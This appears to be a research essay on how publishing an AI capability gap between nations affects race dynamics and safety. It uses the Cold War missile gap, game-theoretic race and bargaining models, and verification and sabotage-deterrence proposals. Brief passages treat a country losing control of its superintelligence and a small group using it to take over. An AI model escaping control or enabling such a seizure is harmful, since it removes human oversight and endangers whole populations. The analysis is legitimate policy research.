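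Interested parties have raised alarms about the AI race too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that America had to win the "AI War". Scale AI sells AI services, so it stood to gain if the government agreed, much as Convair did. Its warning might still be correct, as the Army and Navy's low figures nearly were.

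President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and he was receiving photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane. He could not show them to his critics without revealing the plane. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the U-2 and relied on leaked Air Force estimates, so they thought Eisenhower was either foolish or dishonest when he denied the gap. This is perhaps the best argument for publishing measurements as well as making them, because his accurate information could not calm people who had only the inflated numbers.

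### How the satellites corrected the estimates

The analysts could not prove the absence of missiles with photographs alone, because the cameras might have missed some. One CIA officer calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed as many as half a million construction workers, and nobody could find signs of those workers. The Air Force answered that the search was incomplete. Two officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, suggested in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

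In August 1960 the first successful satellite of the CIA's Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. In June US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 50 and 100 launchers. Better photographs arrived over the summer, and on 21 September they cut it again, to between 10 and 25.

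The CIA history in Bird and Bird sets the forecasts beside the number of launchers that the Soviet Union really had.

| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

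In 1961 the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association, it never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. Belfield and Ruhl, relying on a memoir by the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, write that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at exactly four. But Prados points out that no American national estimate ever gave that figure, and that even the low end of the September estimate's range was more than twice the true number. The best measurement available at the time removed most of the earlier error but was still too high, partly out of caution.

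### Why the United States still built a thousand missiles

The United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new type of ICBM, after the exaggerated figures were corrected. If those figures had driven the build-up, the correction should have ended it. Historians at the JFK Library forum gave several reasons why it continued.

Kaplan attributed the size of the Minuteman force to bargaining within the government. The White House wanted 600 Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000, and Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,000. When Kennedy asked him why, he answered, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." McNamara was also cancelling bombers and a missile defence system, and he thought the military would accept no further cuts. Kaplan added that the generals later got their way, because engineers fitted 550 of the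 missiles with three warheads each and the total number of warheads passed 2,000.

Naftali emphasised that officials wanted insurance against future Soviet strength. The Soviets might start a large missile programme at any time and be ahead in four years, so officials did not want to rely on the small size of the current Soviet force. This fear was better founded than the belief in a missile gap. Penkovskiy had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and its force grew from four launchers to 91 in two years. Planners can learn little about a rival's future strength from an accurate count of its present weapons, and that future strength is what they have to match when their own weapons take years to build.

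Prados gave the correction more credit, telling the forum that the discovery led the United States to cut back the Minuteman programme and reorganise its military planning. Bird and Bird agree that the new estimate gave officials a basis for rethinking weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Naftali suspected that Kennedy later ordered a study of the missile gap because he wanted arguments for buying fewer Minutemen. These accounts are compatible. A thousand missiles was half of what the Joint Chiefs had asked for, and McNamara would have found it harder to refuse the rest if the Soviets had seemed to have 200. Yet even the White House's 600 was 150 times the Soviet force of mid-1961. The correction apparently reduced the build-up, but the services' demands and fear of the future kept it going.

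The United States was already developing the Atlas ICBM, and had scheduled dozens of them, when the agencies issued their forecast in November 1957. Fear of a gap therefore did not start the programme, though it may have made it larger and faster. This history also complicates Belfield and Ruhl's claim that the false gap hastened the arrival of ICBMs.

Some people who stopped fearing a Soviet first strike were still just as worried about the Soviet Union. According to Naftali, American officials now expected Moscow to rely on subversion in poorer countries. As the rivalry shifted to these countries, the Kennedy administration created a group early in 1962 to plan counterinsurgency. The administration also built up conventional forces to fight there.

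### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced in a speech that America had nuclear superiority. His claim rested on far more accurate figures than the missile gap had, and they reassured Americans. They may also have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so. Naftali argued at the JFK Library forum that Khrushchev's security strategy had depended on the Americans not finding out. Drawing on Soviet records released in the early 2000s, he described Khrushchev telling the Soviet leadership that war was now possible and that the Americans were "going to play the game that we've been playing", using military strength to frighten the other side into concessions. Khrushchev decided to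 put pressure on the United States around the world, and Naftali believes this led to the missile crisis.

The speech may not be to blame. Khrushchev had taken risks while his bluff was still working. By Naftali's own account, Khrushchev had decided to threaten Kennedy over Berlin before they met in Vienna in June 1961. He also had other motives for sending missiles to Cuba, an ally that US-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. Naftali acknowledged that Khrushchev had "all kinds of reasons" but considered insecurity the strongest.

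The news was not entirely new, either. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop had reported in the *Washington Post* that American officials now believed the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. If the speech made a difference, it was probably because the government had publicly confirmed the figure. Khrushchev could have ignored a newspaper column, but after the speech his allies and colleagues knew that Washington officially considered him weak.

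Washington could have told Khrushchev in private. The Kennedys had a secret channel to him, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it for this. He was unsure whether a quiet message would have changed Khrushchev's behaviour. Prados thought a private approach could have had potential, perhaps as part of an arms control initiative, but doubted Kennedy was willing to try one before the crisis. Naftali disagreed, pointing out that Kennedy had secretly offered the Soviets better terms on a nuclear test ban than he was discussing with Congress.

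The episode exposes a weakness in the case for measurement. A weak side may depend on its rival's exaggerated fears for protection, and correcting those fears removes that protection. Kennedy did become calmer. In 1963 intelligence officials told him that an enemy could smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States in a suitcase, and he chose to live with the risk because he was confident that American strength deterred the Soviets. But in Naftali's view, the Americans' new sense of security made Khrushchev feel insecure.

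### Knowing whether a rival will hold back

Khrushchev had an accurate figure for the missile gap all along, but he had no assurance that the United States, the stronger side, would refrain from using its advantage. Some advocates of transparency care more about this kind of assurance than about the size of a lead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that each state should prefer that nobody builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race usually assume. But if superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. A rival who saw it coming might also attack to prevent it, and the few people in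 charge of it could take over their own country.

They call this situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side that is sure what its rival will do therefore does best by doing the same, since 10 is better than 2 if the rival holds back and 1 is better than 0 if the rival races. (Their table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first. In the usual order, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.)

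With these payoffs, neither side needs much trust. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less reliable the checks on an agreement need to be. Even weak checks could create some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other comply.

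In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 11p on average, which for every possible p is more than the 10p from holding back. Knowing the rival's choice more accurately would not change the decision to race, unless it allowed the sides to punish each other for breaking an agreement. The disagreement about transparency is therefore partly about what leaders want. If they would rather win than have nobody race, showing them that their rival has stopped will only encourage them to race.

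Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that cares only about its survival might decide to race. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it would go ahead. Credible evidence that China's chance was only 5 per cent would reverse the decision, while evidence that it was 40 per cent would reinforce it. A national AI gap bears only loosely on this chance, because how far behind China is does not show whether it is trying to build superintelligence at all.

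Katzke and Futerman would find that out using satellite images of very large data centres, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They follow the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in arguing that arms control is rare because checks thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control because soldiers and civilians use much the same systems. A superintelligence project should be easier to distinguish as long as it needs the largest data centres, but they concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, could make it harder to detect.

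### The 2026 proposal for open research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed far greater openness. Its *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, recommends an international agreement under which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly together "instead of racing each other in secrecy". In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Each country could see what the others were doing and enforce common limits.

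The group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", Axios' *First look* reported. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the trained parameters. The supporting *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that evaluation results reveal much less than direct use of a model. On this view, publishing a gap in months or points would be a very small part of the openness rivals need.

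Openness on this scale would also close much of the gap, because laggards could copy the leader's methods, and the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to catch up with the most advanced ones. In the race model, the risk is highest when teams are level and know it. The plan therefore depends on the slowdown holding, because if the agreement collapsed after everyone had caught up, the race could restart with no one far enough ahead to risk being cautious. The group hopes to prevent this partly through "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to computing facilities modelled on nuclear deterrence.

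In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is sympathetic to the idea but doubts that governments will adopt it. Companies would have to surrender extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system of third-party audits, which could check what a developer was doing without revealing its methods to competitors.

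## The case that the effect depends on how much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whoever is ahead always wins, however small the lead, while Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. Their 2023 version of the model, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, varies how much a small lead matters, and they conclude that the effect of publicity depends on this.

### A race with luck

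As in the earlier model, each of two states has a capability x of up to μ and chooses a level of safety s, with the same payoffs and an enmity of e. Its performance is k = x − s, but performance now only tilts the odds. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is decisiveness. The earlier model is the case in which m has no limit.

Suppose both states know that they are equally capable. If one shaves a small amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each extra win is worth es, so the gain is ε × es × m/4. The loss is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now riskier. The two balance when

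s = 2/(em),

or at total safety if m is 2/e or less. States with different capabilities have no such simple formula, but a numerical solution of the same conditions gives the risks below, for an enmity of 0.9 and public information.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster, equal capabilities | Risk of disaster, capabilities 0.9 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
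| 1 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.646 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this model, states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. At m = 50, the effect of publishing the figures depends heavily on whether they show a small gap or a large one.

At m = 1, publishing a gap makes no difference. A state that dropped every precaution against an equal rival would raise its chance of winning only from 50 to 73 per cent, and winning would then mean certain disaster. Whenever m is 1/e or less, total safety is an equilibrium whatever the states know about each other, so publishing a gap does no harm. This is the model's strongest support for the view that the effect of publicity depends on decisiveness.

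Luck also adds risk. A gap of 0.9 is perfectly safe if the leader is certain to win, but at m = 6 the laggard, which has chosen a safety level of only 0.3, wins about 18 per cent of the time.

### The published comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a race with no information is never riskier than one with private information. Whether private or public information is riskier depends on m, which measures how much a small lead matters. In their main figure, which uses an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is riskier when m is below 6 and public information is riskier when m is above 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 version of the paper, says in its abstract that the earlier model's warning about public information "only holds under high decisiveness".

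The explanation depends on how much a state gains by cutting safety. For rivals with equal performance, each unit of safety given up adds m/4 to the chance of winning, so the gain drops from 5 to 1.25 as m falls from 20 to 5. As m falls, close rivals who can see each other's performance therefore quickly become more careful.

Against a rival whose performance differs by 0.3, the same fall in m raises the return to cutting safety from 0.05 to 0.75, because luck now gives the weaker side a chance of winning. A state with private information can't tell whether its rival is close or distant, so it has to average over both cases, and its incentive to cut safety changes slowly at first as m falls.

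The manuscript and the journal article both give a condition for public information to be riskier than private information when the better performer is certain to win, and both mistakenly use a cube where there should be a square. Even the corrected condition applies only if μ is at least 1 + e, which is 1.9 at the figure's enmity. At the figure's μ of 1.44, the private risk is instead 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), and both risks are 0.495. The two curves should therefore meet at the far end of the figure, where Emery-Xu and colleagues mark them as equal in the manuscript. Under the printed condition, they would meet at a μ of 2.84.

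The private-information results have a more serious problem. If μ is close to zero, both states have nearly the same capability and know it, so private and public information should give the same result, s = 2/(em), or 2/m at an enmity of 1. But the published formula for private information gives (2 ln 2)/m, or about 1.39/m. It treats luck as part of the rival's capability, although luck in this model enters only after both states have chosen their safety levels.

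The mistake overstates the risk with private information. At the figure's values of enmity and μ, with m = 4, the published formulas give a risk of about 0.36 with private information and 0.31 with public information. Solving the private case numerically from the payoffs gives about 0.23, which makes private information safer than public. With no information the risk is zero, so risk increases from no information to private to public, as Armstrong and colleagues warned.

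The explanation about close rivals is sound, but it omits the effect of luck on distant ones. At m = 4, equal rivals who can see each other run a 44 per cent risk of disaster, whereas disaster was certain in the earlier model. But a gap of 0.9, which carried no risk in that model, now carries a 13 per cent risk.

The model still shows that publicity can do little harm when a small lead is worth little. It does not establish that publicity makes a moderately decisive race safer than private information would, at least in the figure's example.

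### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests. There, the winner's choice accounts for a share γ of overall safety, between half and all of it, and the loser's choice accounts for the rest.

With no information, this multiplies the equilibrium level of safety by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless safety is already at its maximum. If the two sides count equally (γ = 0.5) and enmity (e) is 0.9, the factor is 0.55. At the figure's μ and a very high m, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

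Safety falls because a state now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution when it wins, but still bears the full loss in performance. The loser also tends to be the weaker side, which usually takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their plain-language summary that this is partly offset because weak states have more reason to be careful if their choices matter even when they lose. In their simulations, the offset is too small to stop risk from rising with the loser's share, including under public information.

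This makes a wide published gap less reassuring. A laggard that gives up on winning may still build and release powerful systems, and the leader's caution does not make those systems safe. AI probably resembles this version of the race more than the basic one, since several developers release powerful models within months of each other.

### Nuclear examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of publicity with four cases, including the missile gap and Sputnik. In their example of a wide and public gap, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but stayed out of a race in which they were visibly far behind. Their example of a small and hidden gap is South Africa, which assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

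Both cases have other explanations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear technology, and those that tried to build one risked retaliation. South Africa was also hiding its weapons program from two superpowers that were far ahead of it, so it is a poor example of a close race.

The atomic bomb is a more useful example because how decisive the race seemed changed over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction, ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take and was spending far more on development. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still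 worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

The model predicts this when m rises. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so its fear of a German victory grew during the same period as its confidence in the bomb. Higher enmity would have had much the same effect.

### How decisive is a lead of months in AI?

Suppose total safety would delay the leading country by a year. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap would then be a lead of 0.67 in the model. If both sides chose the same level of safety, the leader would win 66 per cent of the time when a lead matters less (m = 1) and 98 per cent when it matters more (m = 6). The published gap would be the same in both cases, but the country behind would have far more reason to take risks at m = 6.

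The main argument that a small lead matters a lot is that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first developer to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. That developer's models would help build better models, which would speed up the next round, and rivals without such models would fall further behind every month.

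*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes some developers as expecting an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. The companies are already handing research work, and some of its review, to AI agents. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case, in which the winner's advantage is large enough to give each side a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can.

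The evidence that a small lead would compound is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), assuming that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters gave an 18 per cent chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two. Benchmarks of research engineering omit some of the slower work, such as handling ambiguous goals and waiting to learn whether a change helps. These bottlenecks could stop a small lead from growing even if AI agents write most of the code.

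A lead may also not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that fixing this would take more than a few months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. oiip's *The Great AI Game* calls the contest between the United States and China "first-past-the-post" but observes that open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. If this continues, the leader gets only a few months of exclusive use.

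Military adoption is slower still. A 2026 analysis in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to turn a new AI model into a battlefield advantage. They need clean data, secure places to run the model and clear rules about who may rely on it, and they have to connect it to systems that weren't designed for AI. Many military AI systems also depend on an internet connection that an enemy would try to cut.

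On this view, the country with the slightly weaker model could easily field the better weapon. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to use. *Against racing to AGI* adds that military strength may still depend mainly on having many weapons such as drones.

Slow adoption affects enmity as well as decisiveness. It makes a lead in models a poor guide to who will first gain a military advantage, and it reduces the immediate harm of losing the race for the best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes how quickly a win becomes a military advantage in the size of the prize. A government that expected to have years to respond would have less reason to take risks with safety at any value of m.

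The two arguments are compatible because they concern different benefits of a lead. An eight-month lead might matter little to an army but a great deal to a company whose models are about to take over its research. If automated research then extended that lead to several years, the army would eventually benefit too. Slow adoption therefore undermines the compounding argument only if rivals can catch up in the meantime.

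Countries can also compete for economic advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. According to the paper, a leader may not need the best models, because winning at deployment and infrastructure could be enough. A published gap between models would then be a poor measure of performance in the economic competition.

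How decisive governments believe a small lead to be may matter more than how decisive it is. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy that, according to The Cipher Brief, said moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. An official who accepts this will probably treat a small lead as important, even if the Pentagon is slow to use new models. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that such beliefs could also spread fear. A state that doubts a small lead matters might still cut safety if it thinks its rival believes it does.

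### What could stand in for a measurement

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify and vary it in their simulations instead.

The closest thing to a number for how much a lead matters comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company's chance of winning depends on arrival dates, with a sensitivity of 0.075 per month. In the usual form of such a contest between two companies, one with an eight-month lead would have a 65 per cent chance of winning. If total safety took a year, m would be about 0.9, low enough for both sides to take every precaution in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

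But Gan assumed that the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the sensitivity that produces that share, rather than estimating the sensitivity from real contests. In some versions of the model, such as those with a dangerous period shorter than about 13 months, no value produces that share.

Gan also gives a reason to think low sensitivity could still be harmful. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, so even a modest prize for being first can greatly speed up the race.

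Roussel and colleagues model decisiveness inversely, through a parameter for technological uncertainty. States in their model can either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a pause rational under more conditions, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. They chose these values to compare cases and did not measure them either.

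One possible substitute is what developers and officials say about the future. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that express certainty about the path to a technology, or expect rapid progress, probably think the race is decisive. Researchers could ask developers when they expect particular milestones and how sure they are. This would measure their beliefs, which help predict behaviour but could be wrong.

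If small leads already compounded enough to make the race highly decisive, the leader should be pulling away. Instead, Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag since 2023 have ranged from four to 14 months. This is some evidence against compounding so far, although the same country has stayed in front, and automated research could break the pattern. Publishers could make their figures more informative by reporting how long each lead lasted and how long the leading model took to reach the armies, laboratories and companies that were supposed to benefit from it.

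## Whether a narrow or a wide gap is more dangerous

The leader can use the measured gap to estimate how long its rival will need to match what the leader has already released, and the laggard can use it to see how far behind it is. A laggard that doubts it can catch up has to consider what else it could do.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, narrow gaps are more dangerous because a laggard close behind forces the leader to give up safety. A laggard far behind is harmless in this model only because each team can do nothing except choose its level of safety once. In models where teams can also wait, bargain or attack, a wide gap can be more dangerous.

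### Waiting for safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be the first to deploy a technology, such as an AI weapon, that would bring a decisive advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, which both can see. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better.

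A state that tries to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but a version at the edge of a state's knowledge is also much more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Here e is enmity, which is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

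Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The laggard can deploy only a version it barely understands. If it waits, it may reach level 2, where it could deploy an equally powerful version far more safely. So the laggard waits unless it badly wants to win and its current version has a reasonable chance of working.

Let q be the chance that an attempt with a level 1 version ends the race, by victory or by disaster, and let r be the chance that a level 2 state causes a disaster when it uses that version. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the outcome depends on e × q:

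- At 2r or less, both states wait until one masters the technology, and there is no risk whether or not one is ahead.
- Between 2r and a higher threshold, a tie at level 2 is riskier than a gap.
- Above that threshold, the gap is riskier, because the laggard no longer waits.

If two level 2 states both wait, each loses half the time, so its average loss is e/2. A state that keeps trying the cautious version until the race ends causes a disaster with probability r/q. It has no reason to try if r/q is at least e/2, or equivalently if e × q is at most 2r, which gives the first limit.

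### A worked case

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this result with an example in which a state's most powerful version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a version one level below has a 1 per cent chance. Each state has a 1 per cent chance per period of moving up a level. If q is 14 per cent, which is within the range they consider, an attempt by the laggard has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. A level 2 state using an equally powerful version has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

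Solving the model at these values gives the following risks over the whole race.

| Enmity | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk of disaster once level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | Wait | Wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Wait | Deploy the cautious version | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploy | Deploy the cautious version | 41% | 7% |

When one of the laggard's attempts ends the race, the result is disaster 79 per cent of the time, and the gamble is worth −0.79 on average. A laggard prefers this gamble to losing only if its enmity is above about 0.79, so one with an enmity of 0.9 would gamble and one with an enmity of 0.5 would not. If the more hostile laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance with one-eleventh of the danger per attempt, and the risk of disaster over the race falls from 41 to 7 per cent.

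In this example, a wide gap is safer than a tie at a moderate enmity of 0.5, but only by a small fraction of a percentage point, and it is much more dangerous than a tie at high enmity. Other values would give a different balance. The figures are optimistic because Stafford and colleagues compare the safest equilibrium in each situation.

A laggard so far behind that its technology has almost no chance of working will not deploy it. The most dangerous laggard is hostile and still capable of winning. Stafford and colleagues note that such a laggard can make the leader more reckless too, because a leader that expects the laggard to cause a disaster has a reason to end the race first. Their results are similar when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it, and when even the highest level of knowledge is unsafe.

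This model assumes that both states always know each other's level, so it cannot show whether publishing a gap is better than hiding it. It does suggest that publishing could be dangerous if a hostile government learned that it was further behind than it had thought, because it might then stop waiting for safer technology.

This model differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because it gives close rivals a reason to wait, which theirs does not. Each of two equal rivals has an even chance of mastering the technology first, and that chance is worth more than a reckless attempt today.

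### Conceding in return for technology

A laggard that sees a wide gap can concede, gamble on deploying an unsafe system, or sabotage the leader. Conceding is easier if the laggard gets something in return. In 2022 two of the same researchers proposed such a bargain, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes two states that gather AI discoveries one at a time. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and brings its owner a lasting benefit at the other's expense. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Every ordinary discovery brings a steady return. A state keeps all of that return if its rival lacks the discovery and splits it if the rival has it.

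Under the pact, the laggard stops its research and concedes the breakthrough to the leader. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets free technology, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a wide gap is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard with no hope of making the breakthrough has no other reason to do research. When they bring more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a race can be avoided only if both sides prefer the pact, under which the leader shares its discoveries. The gap must then be wide enough that the laggard has a poor chance of winning, or the laggard will refuse the pact, but narrow enough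 that the laggard could realistically overtake the leader, or the leader will keep its discoveries to itself.

In one case that Stafford and Trager work out, winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The laggard would rather race when the gap is one discovery, and the leader would rather race when it is three or more, so the pact holds only at a gap of two. Since one discovery in ten is transformative on average, a gap of two is about a fifth of the expected distance to the breakthrough.

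High stakes help to create this window. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never fear a race enough to offer it.

A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology when offering money would fail. With money alone, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to resume racing, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money at the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible, so the leader keeps its promise.

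Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as a bargain with countries that were close enough to building a bomb to be a threat, but not so close that they would refuse the deal. Dane Swango, whom they cite, rejects that reading, pointing out that the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries outside the treaty.

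Publishing the gap could help two governments see whether a pact is possible, but it could also end an existing one. In the worked case, a leader that shares discoveries because it thinks its lead is two would stop if it learned that the lead was three. A pact can survive without exact monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that some versions hold when the leader cannot see the laggard's research, and others hold when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries.

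### Attacking before the leader finishes

Research on nuclear weapons offers the most developed account of when a state attacks a rival's programme. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) includes a model, written with Muhammet Bas, in which one state has nuclear weapons and watches another try to build them. The programme has to pass two stages, each of unpredictable length, and the nuclear-armed state gets only occasional intelligence about its progress.

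Suppose the observer knows that the programme has reached the final stage. It attacks if

p − a + x(p − p′) > 1 + x(a + b), with x = δλ/(1 − δ).

Here p is the observer's chance of winning a war now, and p′ is its chance once the rival has the weapon. The two sides' costs of war are a and b, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and δ is how much the states value the next period relative to the present one. The left side is what war brings now, plus the later concessions it spares the observer. On the right, 1 is the most the observer could extract from its rival while the programme is unfinished, and the rest is the saving from staying at peace.

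With p = 0.8, p′ = 0.4, war costs of 0.05 for each side and δ = 0.95, the observer attacks if λ is above about 4.4 per cent, that is, if it expects the weapon within about 23 periods. It would tolerate a programme that it expected to take 50 periods and attack one that it expected to take ten.

An observer that does not know which stage the programme has reached waits at first, but it grows more suspicious with each period without news. Eventually it may attack without any evidence that the final stage has begun. Coe calls such a war "mistaken" if the programme turns out to have been at an early stage. Better intelligence makes these wars less likely, because an observer that expects to learn the truth can wait.

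Bas and Coe (2016) present a later version of the model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. They find that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most of these confrontations developed and ended. They also warn that better monitoring can sometimes encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons.

A national AI gap is a poor guide to the risk that the country behind will attack, because it doesn't show how close the leader is to a decisive capability. A rival has little reason to attack a country that is two years ahead but decades from that capability, and a strong reason to attack one that is three months ahead and expects to reach it in six months.

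The two cases also differ in who would attack whom. In the nuclear model, the observer is the stronger state, and its rival has no bomb to retaliate with. An AI laggard would be attacking the leader, and in the case of the United States and China, the leader has nuclear weapons.

Bas and Coe have also studied deals to stop nuclear programmes, and found almost the reverse of the pattern in the technology-sharing pact. In their account, deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and least likely in between. Later deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects a late deal will turn down an early offer and keep working. If AI followed this pattern, others would have to offer a laggard more to hold back if evidence showed it was catching up.

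### Mutual threats to disable AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep rivals from racing. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

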